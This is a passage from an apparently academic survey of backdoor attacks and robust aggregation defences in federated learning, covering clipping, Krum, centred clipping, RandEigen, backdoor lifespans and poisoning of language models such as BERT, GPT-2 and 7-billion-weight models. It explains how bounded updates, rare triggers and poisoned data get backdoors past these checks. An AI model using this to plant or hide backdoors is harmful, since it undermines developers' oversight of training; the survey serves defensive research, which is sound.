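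### Why a rule needs a memory

Krum and the trimmed mean ignore who sent what in earlier rounds. If 10 per cent of the updates in each round contain an unusual push, it may come from rare but genuine examples held by different honest participants each time, and the server should then include it. The push may instead come from the same dishonest 10 per cent of participants every round, and then the server should exclude it. When the vectors are the same in both cases, a rule that ignores earlier rounds gives the same result, so it must be wrong in at least one of them.

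Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that no such rule can avoid this problem. Let δ be the dishonest share of participants, σ² the total variance of an honest gradient, and μ a measure of how sharply the error surface curves. For some training problems, the final error remains at least on the order of

δσ² / μ

however long training lasts. The result covers Krum, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and Bulyan. It concerns errors on the ordinary task, but the same weakness helps an attacker who wants to repeat a small push towards a backdoor.

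Their remedy is for each participant to send a running average of its gradients, called momentum:

mₜ = (1 − β)gₜ + βmₜ₋₁

Here gₜ is the newest gradient, and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old gradients fade. Independent noise partly cancels in the average, but a shift repeated in every round does not. The standard deviation of the noise falls to about 23 per cent if β is 0.9 and to about 7 per cent if β is 0.99. In the billion-weight example, the room shrinks from 3.2 to 0.73 and 0.22 respectively. A shift of 0.2σ in every weight, which Baruch and colleagues' attackers hid easily, would be nearly three times the standard deviation of the honest averages at a β of 0.99.

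Infrequent synchronisation has a similar effect. If a site trains alone for 500 steps before it sends its accumulated change, the part of that change it shares with other sites grows about 500-fold, but independent noise grows only about 22-fold. Comparisons between sites in low-communication training may therefore be stricter than comparisons between single gradients.

The attacker can send anything in place of its own momentum, so it can still move the model, though by less. The server must also be able to recognise participants from one round to the next. Karimireddy and colleagues show that no aggregation rule can converge to the right solution if the dishonest participants can change places with others in every round. They suggest registering participants in advance, which is difficult in a run that anyone may join or leave.

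### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues also proposed a new rule, centred clipping, which uses the previous round's result as a reference point v. The server computes

v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

Centred clipping limits each update's distance from the previous result, v, to a radius τ, whereas ordinary norm clipping limits its distance from zero. Suppose there are ten participants, v is (10, 0) and the honest updates are still close to v. A dishonest participant sends (−10, 0). Norm clipping with a bound of 10 leaves this update unchanged, so it moves the average by 2. Centred clipping with τ = 2 reduces this to 0.2. Honest participants whose updates are far from v also keep some influence, because the server shortens their differences from v without discarding them.

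The researchers tested the rules on the same set of photographs, with 25 participants, five of them dishonest, and a network with more layers. Without momentum, Baruch and colleagues' attack greatly reduced the accuracy of every robust rule, including centred clipping. With momentum, all the rules generally did better, and centred clipping came very close to training without an attacker. The formal guarantee is much looser, since it covers a dishonest share of at most 10 per cent and, at that share, allows an error about 20 times the typical distance between two honest updates.

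Centred clipping can also fail. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack designed around the method's reference point, which cut image classifiers' accuracy by up to 33 per cent.

Both groups measured accuracy on ordinary inputs. Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate, open problem, especially when participants hold different kinds of data. Their method reduces how far an attacker can push the model in each round, but they do not show that the remaining pushes are too small to plant a backdoor.

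### Checks on direction, clustering and loss

Servers can also use checks that don't rely on distance. A common one measures the angle between each update and a reference, such as the average of all the updates, and rejects updates whose angle is too large. This catches an attacker who reverses the honest direction. It is much less effective against one who adds a component at right angles to that direction, because noise adds similar components to honest updates.

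The billion-weight example shows how loose the check must be. If the common vector g has length 1 and each honest update contains noise of length 3.2, two honest updates point about 85 degrees apart. An update made of g plus a backdoor push of length 3.2 makes the same angle with g as an honest update does. The check can be much stricter with less noise, because two honest updates are only about 37 degrees apart if the noise has length 0.5.

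FLTrust, a federated learning defence, obtains a reliable reference by giving the server some training data of its own. Özfatura and colleagues object that participants often can't share such data for privacy reasons. A company training a language model at several sites wouldn't have this problem, because it already holds the data.

One early clustering check sorts the participants' values for each weight into two clusters and discards the smaller one if their centres are too far apart. This can expose several colluders who push the same weights in the same way. But a single attacker whose values lie within the honest range doesn't form a separate cluster, and Baruch and colleagues regard the method as a version of the trimmed mean with the same weakness. The check may also discard honest updates. If most phones in a federated system contain English text and a few contain Welsh, for example,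 the Welsh updates may form the smaller cluster.

A loss check, like Gauntlet's scoring, measures how an update changes the model's error on sample data. It is good at finding updates that damage the model but can easily miss a backdoor, because the sample data are unlikely to contain the trigger. The server can then detect only the backdoor's side effects, such as the loss of accuracy in Baruch and colleagues' photograph tests, and must tell them apart from ordinary variation between honest updates.

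### Why varied data forces the checks to be loose

All these methods work best when honest participants send similar updates. Karimireddy and colleagues ran a test without attackers, training a classifier on handwritten digits with each class half as common as the one before. Sixteen participants each computed a gradient from one picture at a time. With Krum or either of two kinds of median, the classifier learned only the two most common classes, which made up about 75 per cent of the data, because gradients from the other eight always looked like outliers. The trimmed mean and centred clipping did not have this problem.

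A developer who wants the model to learn from unusual data therefore has to accept unusual updates. This also makes an attacker's updates harder to filter out, especially when the trigger is a rare input, as in edge-case backdoors.

Some of the cost is unavoidable. If G² is the largest average squared difference between honest participants' gradients, Allouah and colleagues prove that a robust version of gradient descent can reach a point where the squared length of the honest gradient is at most

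4κG² + (a term that shrinks as 1/T)

after T rounds. More training removes the second term but not the first. No method can guarantee an error below about (f/n)G² when honest data differ this much. Momentum doesn't help here, because differences between participants' datasets persist from round to round and do not average out like random noise.

Allouah and colleagues propose to bring the error close to that minimum with nearest neighbour mixing. Before applying Krum or a median, the server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself. In the earlier example with the updates 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and −5, this replaces each of the four honest values with 1.075. In practice the honest updates do not become identical, but their variance falls to roughly f/n of its original value, so they differ less when the server applies the next rule. On standard image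 tasks, the method preserved accuracy under attack much better than earlier ones. A malicious update that is close to the honest ones still enters the averages, so mixing dilutes a small push but does not remove it.

### Newer high-dimensional aggregators

Krum, medians and trimmed means all allow an error that can grow with √d, where d is the number of weights in the model. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that no rule that treats weights separately can guarantee an error below the order of √(εd), where ε is the share of dishonest updates. Statisticians have had methods with smaller errors for some time, but these needed memory proportional to d², which is impossible for a large model.

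*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) introduced RandEigen, whose running time grows only slightly faster than the size of its input. To save time, the server first compresses the updates with a random projection that roughly preserves the distances between them. Colluders who push in the same direction make the updates vary more along that direction, so the server finds the direction with the greatest variance and removes updates at random, with a higher chance of removing those further from the average along that direction. It repeats this until the greatest variance stops changing.

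If 10 of 100 participants push a distance r in the same direction, they add about 0.09r² to the variance in that direction. This exceeds the honest variance, σ², when r is greater than about 3.3σ, regardless of the number of weights in the model. Krum's threshold in the billion-weight example was about 31,600σ.

This comparison needs far more participants than real training runs have. RandEigen's guarantee measures error against the greatest spread of the honest updates in any single direction, while earlier rules use their total spread. But 100 updates can differ from their average in at most 99 independent directions, so the total spread is at most about ten times the greatest single-direction spread. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* says that measuring spread by direction may improve the error by a factor of √d, where d is the number of weights, but the full improvement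 would take at least as many participants as weights. The constants in the proved bounds also matter. With 100 participants, 8 of them dishonest, Lee and colleagues' formula limits the error to about 121 times the greatest single-direction spread, while the 2026 result for Krum limits it to at most about 25 times that spread.

Proofs like these often give loose limits, and RandEigen did much better in experiments. With 20 of 100 participants dishonest, it reduced the success rate of one backdoor in digit classifiers from 20 to 5 per cent and that of another from 30 to 3 per cent. In a test on BERT, an older language model with about 130 million weights, 4 of the 20 participants planted a backdoor that succeeded every time under plain averaging. RandEigen reduced the backdoor's success rate to 6.6 per cent and kept accuracy at 92.4 per cent.

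RandEigen also withstood HiDRA, an attack designed against the practical versions of earlier filters. To save memory, those versions processed the weights in blocks of 1,000, which weakened their guarantees. HiDRA cut accuracy on digits to about 10 per cent with those filters, but accuracy stayed at 93 per cent with RandEigen. RandEigen also took about 2 seconds per round instead of 37.

Lee and colleagues chose attacks that visibly bias the average, and they observe that poisoned gradients are often much larger than clean ones. They explicitly exclude attacks that bias each step only slightly but still succeed over the whole training run. An attacker would have to use this kind of attack to plant a backdoor when each update is bounded.

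## The view that clipped implants are too weak to last

An attacker whose updates must stay within limits can push the model only a little at a time. Some researchers think such an attacker poses little danger, because a real one could control only a tiny share of the participants. They argue that a simple limit on the norm of each update is enough to stop an attacker that small. Others have found that backdoors fade once the attacker stops participating.

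If this is right, model-organism studies overstate the danger of bounded implants. Model organisms are trained with no aggregation rule to limit the updates and no honest participants to push the weights back, so their backdoors could easily outlast one built from clipped updates.

### One attacker in every round

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* reports the best-known experiment supporting this view. The researchers trained a small network on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 3,383 people with about 100 images each. The server chose 30 of these users per round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s written by certain people as 1s. Honest users could hold correctly labelled copies of those 7s, so their updates could work against the backdoor.

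In most rounds, 90 per cent of honest updates had a norm below 2. The attacker controlled one of the 30 users in every round, knew the bound and enlarged each update to reach it. A bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary digits, but a bound of 5 did not stop it. With the bound at 5, adding a little random noise weakened the attack without much harm to the model.

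The reach formula can't explain this result by itself. It implies that the attacker could move the model by 10 over 100 rounds if every push pointed the same way and nothing undid it. Honest updates probably reversed much of each push before the next one arrived.

Even without a bound, the attack's success depended heavily on the attacker's share of the users, and it declined when that share fell below 1 per cent. One attacker in every round corresponds to 3.3 per cent of all users, and one in every tenth round to 0.33 per cent. The attack also became harder as the attacker targeted more people's handwriting.

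Sun and colleagues claimed only that clipping limits known attacks. Their attacker fitted each update to the clipping bound one round at a time, and they suggested that an attacker who planned over many rounds might do better.

### How many participants an attacker could control

Earlier studies of attacks that try to ruin a federated model usually gave the attacker 20 to 50 per cent of the participants. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, consider this absurd for real systems. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25 per cent of them would control 250 million phones. They put the realistic maximum at about 0.1 per cent for an attacker who can only corrupt the data on a device, and 0.01 per cent for one who breaks into the device and writes its updates directly.

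Their reasons are mostly about cost. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each, or rent or build a network of hacked ones, then avoid security software and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Someone with that much access could use it to steal passwords or commit advertising fraud instead. An insider at the app's developer might reach a much larger share of phones, but would probably control the server too, and no aggregation rule can protect against that.

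If the server picks 30 phones per round, as in the EMNIST experiment, an attacker who controls 0.1 per cent of the phones would take part about once every 33 rounds, and one who controls 0.01 per cent would take part about once every 333.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attacks on three datasets. Even when the attacker controlled 1 per cent of the participants, attacks on models trained with existing robust rules reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Norm clipping protected the model as well as more complicated rules did and needed much less computation. On small colour photographs, clipping left ordinary accuracy at 86.6 per cent, the same as plain averaging, while Krum reduced it to 46.9 per cent. Some protection was still necessary, because with plain averaging an attacker controlling 0.01 per cent of the participants cut accuracy on handwritten characters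 from 83.4 to 73.4 per cent.

These experiments measured damage to the model's overall accuracy, so they are weak evidence about backdoors. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) has the same limitation. It found that poisoned data from up to 5 per cent of participants had a negligible effect on accuracy.

The cost estimates also assume that the operator keeps out fake accounts. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) prices a fake participant at $1 and a hacked one at $100. In a system with about 3,400 participants, a 5 per cent share would cost $179 with fakes and $17,000 with hacked devices. With a norm bound in place, the fakes reduced accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for hacked devices. Still, if the operator doesn't check who is joining, almost anyone could afford enough fakes to reach a share 50 times larger than Shejwalkar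 and colleagues' upper estimate.

An attacker might not need to control any participants. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) argues that untrusted data held by honest participants can be a greater practical threat than a few malicious participants.

The argument from small shares is weakest when a few sites train a large model together. One contributor out of 20 is 5 per cent of the total and takes part in every round. For organisations such as banks and hospitals, Shejwalkar and colleagues rely instead on contracts and professionally maintained software. These make an attacker less likely, but they don't weaken one who gets in. An open run like the one that produced Covenant-72B has no such contracts, so its protection has to come from its checks on updates.

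### Common and rare inputs

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) tested norm bounds against three attacks designed to work within them. One model was a digit classifier trained with the same 3,383 writers, 30 per round, and the other was a photograph classifier trained with 100 participants, 40 per round. The attacker wanted the first to read 7s as 1s and the second to label green cars as birds.

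Without a bound, one attacker in every round kept the attack success rate above 95 per cent on digits and 80 per cent on photographs. The researchers set the bound at 1.5 times the median norm, because a bound at the median would have affected half of all updates and slowed training. The 1.5-times bound stopped the attacks without slowing training. On digits it ranged from 0.24 to 0.86, far below the 3 that had worked in the earlier experiment. A fixed bound of 10 on digits or 30 on photographs was too loose to stop the attacks.

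The defence weakened as the attacker's share grew. On digits, the attack's success rate was close to zero when the attacker held up to 2 of the 30 places in each round, but exceeded 50 per cent with 8. On photographs, it was low with up to 2 of the 40 places and exceeded 50 per cent with 20. Attackers who trained on mislabelled pictures but otherwise followed the rules had at least 60 per cent of the success rate of those who crafted their updates. Clipping therefore removed much of the advantage of tampering with updates, but mislabelled data could still influence the model.

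Backdoors for rare inputs were much more successful, despite the bound and with only one attacker per round. One that targeted 7s written in a European style reached a 50 per cent success rate on digits after 75 rounds, and one that targeted a single airline's planes reached the same rate on photographs after 500 rounds. Under the same conditions, backdoors for common inputs stayed below 10 per cent throughout.

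Lycklama and colleagues also added an artificial pattern to common pictures, which then behaved much more like rare ones. This matters for language models because an attacker can choose a trigger that almost never occurs in ordinary text. The best evidence that clipping limits backdoors comes from backdoors on common inputs, which such an attacker doesn't need.

The researchers still consider norm bounds valuable for training on phones, because a slow attack requires the attacker to take part repeatedly. They estimate that this would require control of more than 1 per cent of the devices, or hundreds of thousands in a large system. A site that joins every round of a large training run does not face this obstacle.

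### Why backdoors fade

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, measured how long backdoors last by their lifespan, the number of rounds for which the attack success rate stays above a threshold after the attacker's last update. If a(t) is the success rate t rounds after that update and κ is the threshold, usually 50 per cent, the lifespan is

L = max{t : a(t) > κ}

They explain the fading with a simple case in which the attacker has changed a single weight. If the model also uses this weight for its ordinary task, honest updates may push it back, and the change is less likely to remain after each round. If each round has a 5 per cent chance of undoing the change, it is more likely than not to have disappeared after 14 rounds. With a 0.5 per cent chance, this takes 139 rounds. Real backdoors involve many weights, so they usually weaken gradually, but how long they last still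 depends on how much honest training disturbs those weights.

In *Chameleon*, Dai and Li (2023) investigated which honest data disturb a backdoor. They planted one that made a classifier label cars in front of striped walls as birds. Removing other car pictures from the honest participants' data made the backdoor last much longer, while removing pictures of unrelated things made little difference. Honest participants can therefore erase a backdoor without seeing its trigger if they have similar inputs that are correctly labelled. Dai and Li expect this kind of forgetting to erase any backdoor eventually, however strong the attacker.

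Clipped backdoors can fade quickly once the attacker leaves. Zhang and colleagues trained a next-word predictor on Reddit posts from 8,000 simulated devices, ten of which took part in each round. The server clipped updates at the smallest bound that did not impair training. One attacker took part in 40 consecutive rounds, long enough for a conventional attack to reach a 100 per cent success rate on every trigger. After it left, the backdoors for three sets of trigger phrases lasted 11, 17 and 18 rounds.

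These figures strongly support the view that clipped implants don't last. With ten devices per round, an attacker who controlled 0.01 per cent of all devices would take part about once every 1,000 rounds. Even if taking part once planted a backdoor as strong as those planted by taking part 40 times, it would be gone long before the attacker took part again.

Longer attacks had longer-lasting effects, as this table of lifespans for the three sets of phrases shows:

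| Rounds of attack | Conventional attack | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11, 17, 18 | 67, 70, 54 |
| 60 | 18, 25, 63 | 110, 105, 147 |
| 80 | 44, 78, 124 | 197, 123, 235 |
| 100 | 55, 108, 159 | 235, 173, 173 |

With the conventional attack, backdoors lasted five to nine times as long when the attack ran for 2.5 times as many rounds. All these backdoors came from clipped updates, and even the shortest attack reached a 100 per cent success rate. The success rate at the end of an attack is therefore a poor guide to how long the backdoor will last, and the amount of training behind it seems to matter separately. This is a good reason to doubt that a heavily trained research backdoor and a lightly planted one would last equally long. But a participant who stays longer can also plant a more durable backdoor without exceeding the clipping bound.

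### Attacks that lasted longer

The last column of the table shows the attack that Zhang and colleagues designed to conflict less with honest training. When the attack ran for 40 rounds, its backdoors lasted three to six times as long as those from the conventional attack. In a larger test with 100 devices per round, one attacker took part in 150 rounds and supplied 1 in 2,000 of all the updates in the run. The backdoor then lasted 154 rounds, compared with 56 for the conventional attack.

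Dai and Li's attack, called Chameleon, lasted longer still on photographs. They used 100 participants, ten per round, and one attacker took part in each of 150 or 230 rounds. Under clipping, three of its backdoors had lifespans of 1,106, 264 and 661 rounds, compared with 283, 70 and 229 for the best of three earlier attacks. Dai and Li chose the largest clipping bound that did not damage training, so it may have been fairly loose.

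Other defences shortened these lifespans considerably. The table gives them in rounds for the third backdoor, which made the model label bicycles on a black background as castles:

| Defence | Chameleon | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 661 | 112 |
| Clipping and weak noise | 150 | 47 |
| Clipping and Krum | 72 | 53 |
| Clipping and FLAME | 102 | 30 |

A developer who combined defences, as FLAME does, would have much more reason to expect a backdoor to fade than one who used clipping alone. A conventional attack lasted 133 rounds under clipping, longer than Neurotoxin did, so Neurotoxin's advantage on Reddit posts did not carry over to this task.

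The attacker in *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) needed far fewer rounds. It controlled one participant out of 100 for 50 rounds, in which the server would choose that participant about five times. Just after this period, the attack succeeded on every triggered picture with a clipping bound of 1.0 and on 91 per cent with a bound of 0.1. Under several other defences, the success rate stayed close to 100 per cent for 2,000 rounds, and under the trimmed mean the attack remained effective for up to 1,200. A single participant using Neurotoxin had a success rate below 1 per cent under the same conditions.

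Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, removed the attackers after 400 rounds and found that the backdoor remained effective for more than 1,000 further rounds under FLAME. They also compared seven attacks under a clipping bound of 3. Three older attacks, including Neurotoxin, had success rates of about 10 per cent or less, but the other four exceeded 95 per cent. The finding that clipping stops known attacks therefore depended on which attacks were known at the time.

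The longest lifespans may overstate how long planted backdoors last. Qin and colleagues' attacker adjusts the trigger until it works on copies of the model. Wang and colleagues point out that a trigger that works like an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input that causes a model to make an error, may exploit an existing weakness without creating a separate backdoor. The success rate could then stay high through honest training because there was little planted behaviour to erase. Testing the same trigger on a model trained without the attacker would help separate the two effects. Backdoors with fixed triggers, such as the Reddit phrases, don't have this problem.

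Some other durable attacks are less relevant to clipping. *SPA* (2025) reports a success rate above 90 per cent for more than 900 rounds after the attackers left, but the system had no defence. In *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024), Liu, Zhang and colleagues raised the success rate on traffic signs by 57 percentage points, measured 120 rounds after an attack, but their attackers enlarged their updates to survive averaging, and clipping is designed to limit the size of updates.

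A backdoor can also persist at a lower success rate after its measured lifespan ends. *STAIN-FL* (2026) studied federated surveillance systems and found that success rates above 40 per cent fell quickly, but lower ones persisted for hundreds of rounds. In one setting, the rate had not settled below 20 per cent after 919 rounds. By the usual threshold of 50 per cent, that backdoor would have counted as gone long before then. A success rate of 20 per cent might be enough for an attacker who can try a trigger many times.

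### From small classifiers to large language models

Most of these experiments used models with at most a few tens of millions of weights, and the evidence on size is mixed. Zhang and colleagues also attacked GPT-2, which has 120 million weights. They found it easier to backdoor than the small Reddit model, and the backdoor's success rate fell much less after the attacker left. They concluded that backdoors are harder to erase from large models. However, the attack on GPT-2 began at the start of federated training, while the attack on the smaller model began after 2,000 rounds, so size was not the only difference.

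Dai and Li found the opposite for older attacks when they replaced an 18-layer image classifier with a 34-layer one. At a threshold of 40 per cent, the lifespan of a conventional backdoor fell from 215 rounds to 13, and that of a Neurotoxin backdoor from 221 to 7. The lifespan of a Chameleon backdoor fell from 1,120 rounds to 567, though another Chameleon backdoor lasted longer in the deeper network.

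A backdoor's durability may depend more on how much honest data conflicts with it than on its size. Zhang and colleagues planted similar backdoors in image classifiers with 10 and 100 classes. The conventional backdoor lasted 116 rounds with 10 classes and 943 with 100, even though the 100-class attack was shorter. They attribute the difference to each honest participant having less data related to the backdoor in the 100-class case. A large language model learns from far more varied material, and a rare trigger phrase may have almost nothing in common with most of it. On this reasoning, backdoors should fade more slowly in language models than in ten-class image classifiers, but the comparison is indirect.

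Some backdoors in language models have faded with further training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that standard backdoors lost 50 to 70 per cent of their effectiveness after several rounds of clean fine-tuning. Training methods designed to prevent forgetting made the backdoors last longer. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), further training on clean questions and answers gradually suppressed a backdoor that inserted advertisements. Neither result concerns a dishonest participant limited by clipping, since the first attacker acts before the model's release and the second controls the server. *FedGraph* (2026) describes the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning of language models as underexplored.

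Comparisons between the studies are also unreliable. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticise researchers for usually testing defences in isolation, against only a few attacks and with inconsistent settings. The amount of training in a round also varies. If lifespans in rounds carried over to the Covenant-72B run, which is doubtful, a backdoor that lasted 70 rounds would survive for about 2 per cent of the run's nearly 3,700 rounds, and one that lasted 1,106 rounds would survive for about 30 per cent.

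A backdoor's fading during the run also helps the developer only if the attacker stops contributing early enough. When training runs on phones, random selection and the cost of controlling devices make long absences likely. In an open run with a few dozen participants, an attacker could contribute until the final round, leaving no honest rounds to erase the backdoor. The backdoor would then have to survive only the developer's later training, including safety training. Lifespans measured under continued honest training on the original task are a poor guide to whether it would.

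## The view that updates within the limits can still plant a working backdoor

Other researchers doubt that limits on updates can keep backdoors out, because no one can tell from an update's length, or its distance from the others, what behaviour it will produce. A participant can run the prescribed training software unmodified and still send a harmful update by training on false data. If only a small part of that data is poisoned, most of the update comes from ordinary examples, so it looks much like other participants' updates.

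*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* describes such an update as a weighted sum. Leaving out noise, it is about

(1 − λ)·u_task + λ·u_backdoor

where u_task comes from the clean examples, u_backdoor comes from the poisoned ones, and λ is the weight of the poisoned part. The poisoned examples therefore shift the update by λ times the distance between the two parts. If λ is 0.1 and the parts are 10 apart, the shift is 1. In the earlier billion-weight example, honest updates were about 4.5 apart, and this shift would increase the attacker's distance from them by only 2 per cent. Krum could notice that if all honest updates were equally far apart, but the difference is easy to miss when participants' data vary.

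The same study tested a case where no participant was malicious but poisoned examples had entered their data from outside. Ten participants adapted language models with 7 billion weights to answer questions. When 10 per cent of everyone's data was poisoned, the attack success rate was above 92 per cent in every setting, and 2 per cent was enough to raise it above 70 per cent. Once the model had learned the backdoor, it made few errors on the poisoned examples, so they contributed little to the gradient and the affected updates came to resemble clean ones.

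Krum still kept the success rate close to zero when fewer than half of the participants held poisoned data, and failed only when a majority did. When one participant in ten was affected and a tenth of that participant's data was poisoned, the success rate stayed below 1 per cent even without a defence. The study is therefore good evidence about widespread bad data, but a lone attacker would need a considerably more effective attack.

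### False data in place of false updates

Shejwalkar and colleagues think that very few attackers could write their own updates, and that somewhat more could corrupt the data on a device. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove that in some systems, an attacker who could steer the shared model to a target by sending false gradients could also bring it as close as desired to that target by giving false data to honest software.

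The proof concerns personalised federated learning, in which each participant n has a model of their own, θₙ, and everyone also shares a global model, ρ. Training minimises

Σ Lₙ(θₙ, Dₙ) + Σ R(ρ, θₙ)

where Lₙ is the error of participant n's model on their data Dₙ, and R is a penalty for differing from the global model.

Suppose that ten participants each train a model with a single weight, and that the penalty is the squared difference between the personal and global weights. The global weight is then the average of the ten personal ones. Nine honest participants have plenty of data, which gives them personal weights of 1. The attacker wants a global weight of −5 and so needs a personal weight of −59, because (9 − 59)/10 = −5. The attacker can reach this weight without sending a false number, by collecting many examples that a model with a weight of −59 would fit perfectly. Training on them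 with the ordinary software will then give a weight of about −59.

The general proof works the same way. If the attacker's false gradients converge, some fixed personal model would have produced nearly the same gradient, and honest training on enough data labelled by that model will recover it. The proof requires convex losses, a constant learning rate and a guarantee called local PAC* learning. Under this guarantee, a participant who supplies enough data generated from some model will, with high probability, recover that model to any desired accuracy, whatever the others supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression satisfy local PAC* learning.

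They also tried the attack on handwritten digits, against ten honest participants with 6,000 pictures each. With 2,000 artificial pictures, the attacker made the global model classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. Those pictures contained impossible pixel values, and a version of the attack with valid values needed far more data.

The theorem does not show that limits on updates fail. If the penalty is the plain difference instead of its square, each participant's influence on the global model has a fixed maximum, much as under clipping. In the one-weight example, the global weight becomes the median of the personal weights, which is 1, and the attacker achieves nothing. A similar change also stopped the researchers' gradient attack on digits. The theorem is more worrying for a developer who relies on verifying the participants' software, because an attacker who changes only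 the data would pass that check.

The theorem also does not cover language-model pretraining, where participants share one model and have no personal ones. The losses of deep networks are not convex. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that swapping two neurons in a network changes its weights but not its answers, so data cannot identify one correct set of weights. They extend the result only to the last layer of a network whose other layers stay fixed. The theorem gives no upper limit on how much false data the attacker needs.

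Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, constructed data points that imitate malicious gradients in neural network training. In a worst-case scenario, poisoning as little as 1 per cent of the data reduced a network to random guessing. A developer would notice such sabotage, and the result doesn't establish that poisoned data can plant a backdoor as effectively as malicious gradients can.

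### Backdoors for rare inputs

The best-known experiments supporting this view use inputs that honest participants hardly ever have. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) define an edge-case set as one where each example has a probability of at most p in the ordinary data, for some small p above zero. They trained models to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s, and admiring tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

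They tested five defences: norm clipping, Krum, MultiKrum, weak noise and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates). In the photograph and tweet tests, one attacker joined nine honest participants in every tenth round, and so sent 1 per cent of all updates.

An attacker who only trained on poisoned data got the backdoor past clipping and the geometric median. Krum and MultiKrum stopped this attack on photographs, because training on the poisoned ones produced unusually long updates. On tweets, it got past MultiKrum but not Krum. When the attacker also kept each update within a distance chosen for each defence, the backdoor got past all five defences. Krum strengthened it, as in Baruch and colleagues' experiments.

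The clipping bound in the photograph experiment was 2. If the ten participants have equal weight, each of the attacker's updates can move the model by at most 0.2, but a hundred of them can move it by up to 20. In Sun and colleagues' digit experiment, honest updates probably reversed much of each push, but when the backdoor uses a rare input, hardly anyone has data that could reverse it. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving honest participants half of the rare examples, correctly labelled. The backdoor weakened but was still fairly strong, and giving them 90 per cent weakened it further.

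Wider versions of the photograph classifier were easier to backdoor than narrower ones, and the same was true of the tweet classifier. A developer could use a smaller model to make backdoors harder to plant, but it would also do worse at its ordinary task.

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect such backdoors. Suppose that a small change to each of k rare inputs, of length at most ε, would make the model misread it. They prove that an attacker can cause the same errors on the unchanged inputs, without affecting the answers to ordinary training examples, by altering the weights of one layer by no more than

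ε√k / s

Here s is the smallest singular value of a matrix containing the layer's responses to all the examples, and it is small when some of those responses are nearly redundant. If ε is 0.1, k is 100 and s is 2, a change of 0.5 is enough. So a model that can be fooled by small changes to its inputs is also vulnerable to backdoors. The proof also implies that rare inputs are easier to target, because the necessary change is larger when the network represents the targeted inputs and ordinary ones similarly.

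The theorem requires the layer to have at least as many units as there are examples, but no language model has a layer that wide relative to its training text. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, and an attacker might not be able to reach them through clipped and averaged updates.

Wang and colleagues also prove that deciding after training whether a network contains any backdoor is NP-hard, even for a defender who knows the right answer to every input. A fast method that works on every possible network is therefore very unlikely to exist, but a method could still work well on the networks people train in practice.

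### Honest participants with unusual data

A developer could respond with stricter filters, but these also shut out honest participants. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest participants correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, while the attacker had mislabelled ones. Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. MultiKrum occasionally did, but only when several of the ten honest participants took part in the same round.

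In another test, one honest participant had 588 extra pictures of planes from a different airline, correctly labelled. Krum kept the backdoor out, but it also excluded this participant, and the finished model recognised those planes poorly. Without a defence, the model learned both the planes and the backdoor. Similarly, noise reduced accuracy on Southwest planes more than on other pictures.

These results show that strict checks can exclude data from honest participants. In a run that includes hospitals or speakers of minority languages, that data may be the developer's main reason for inviting them.

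### Attackers with few chances

Sun and colleagues had suggested that an attacker who planned over many rounds might do better than theirs. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) tested an attacker who chose each update after estimating how honest participants would change the model in later rounds. In an experiment on photographs, the attacker sent 100 of the run's 20,000 updates, at random times within the first 500 of 2,000 rounds, and the server limited the norm of each update. At the end of the run, 1,500 rounds after the attacks stopped, the backdoor still had a success rate of about 60 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for an attacker who ignored later rounds.

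The advantage was less consistent on text. Averaged over the rounds after the last attack, the success rate was 31 per cent rather than 11 per cent for a next-word predictor, but only 30 per cent rather than 27 per cent for a tweet classifier.

The attacker had few chances, but more than Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. With ten participants per round, 100 updates in 500 rounds is 2 per cent of all updates in that period. The attack also needed more chances when more than 20 participants took part in each round.

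Krum, MultiKrum and the median largely stopped this attack, but they noticeably reduced ordinary accuracy, and Wen and colleagues suggest this is why industrial systems rarely use them. The trimmed mean reduced accuracy less, but it only made the backdoor less durable. This attack was designed to get past norm clipping, and others use updates that Krum still accepts. *Bypassing Krum* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) reports an average success rate of 88 per cent under Krum when three of the ten participants in each round were dishonest.

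### Language models that learn from their neighbours

Biswas and colleagues provide more recent evidence from language models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Sixteen organisations each exchanged adapters with three neighbours for 24 rounds. One dishonest organisation added a trigger word to some of its training examples and replaced the answers with a fixed refusal. It then trained as usual, without enlarging its updates.

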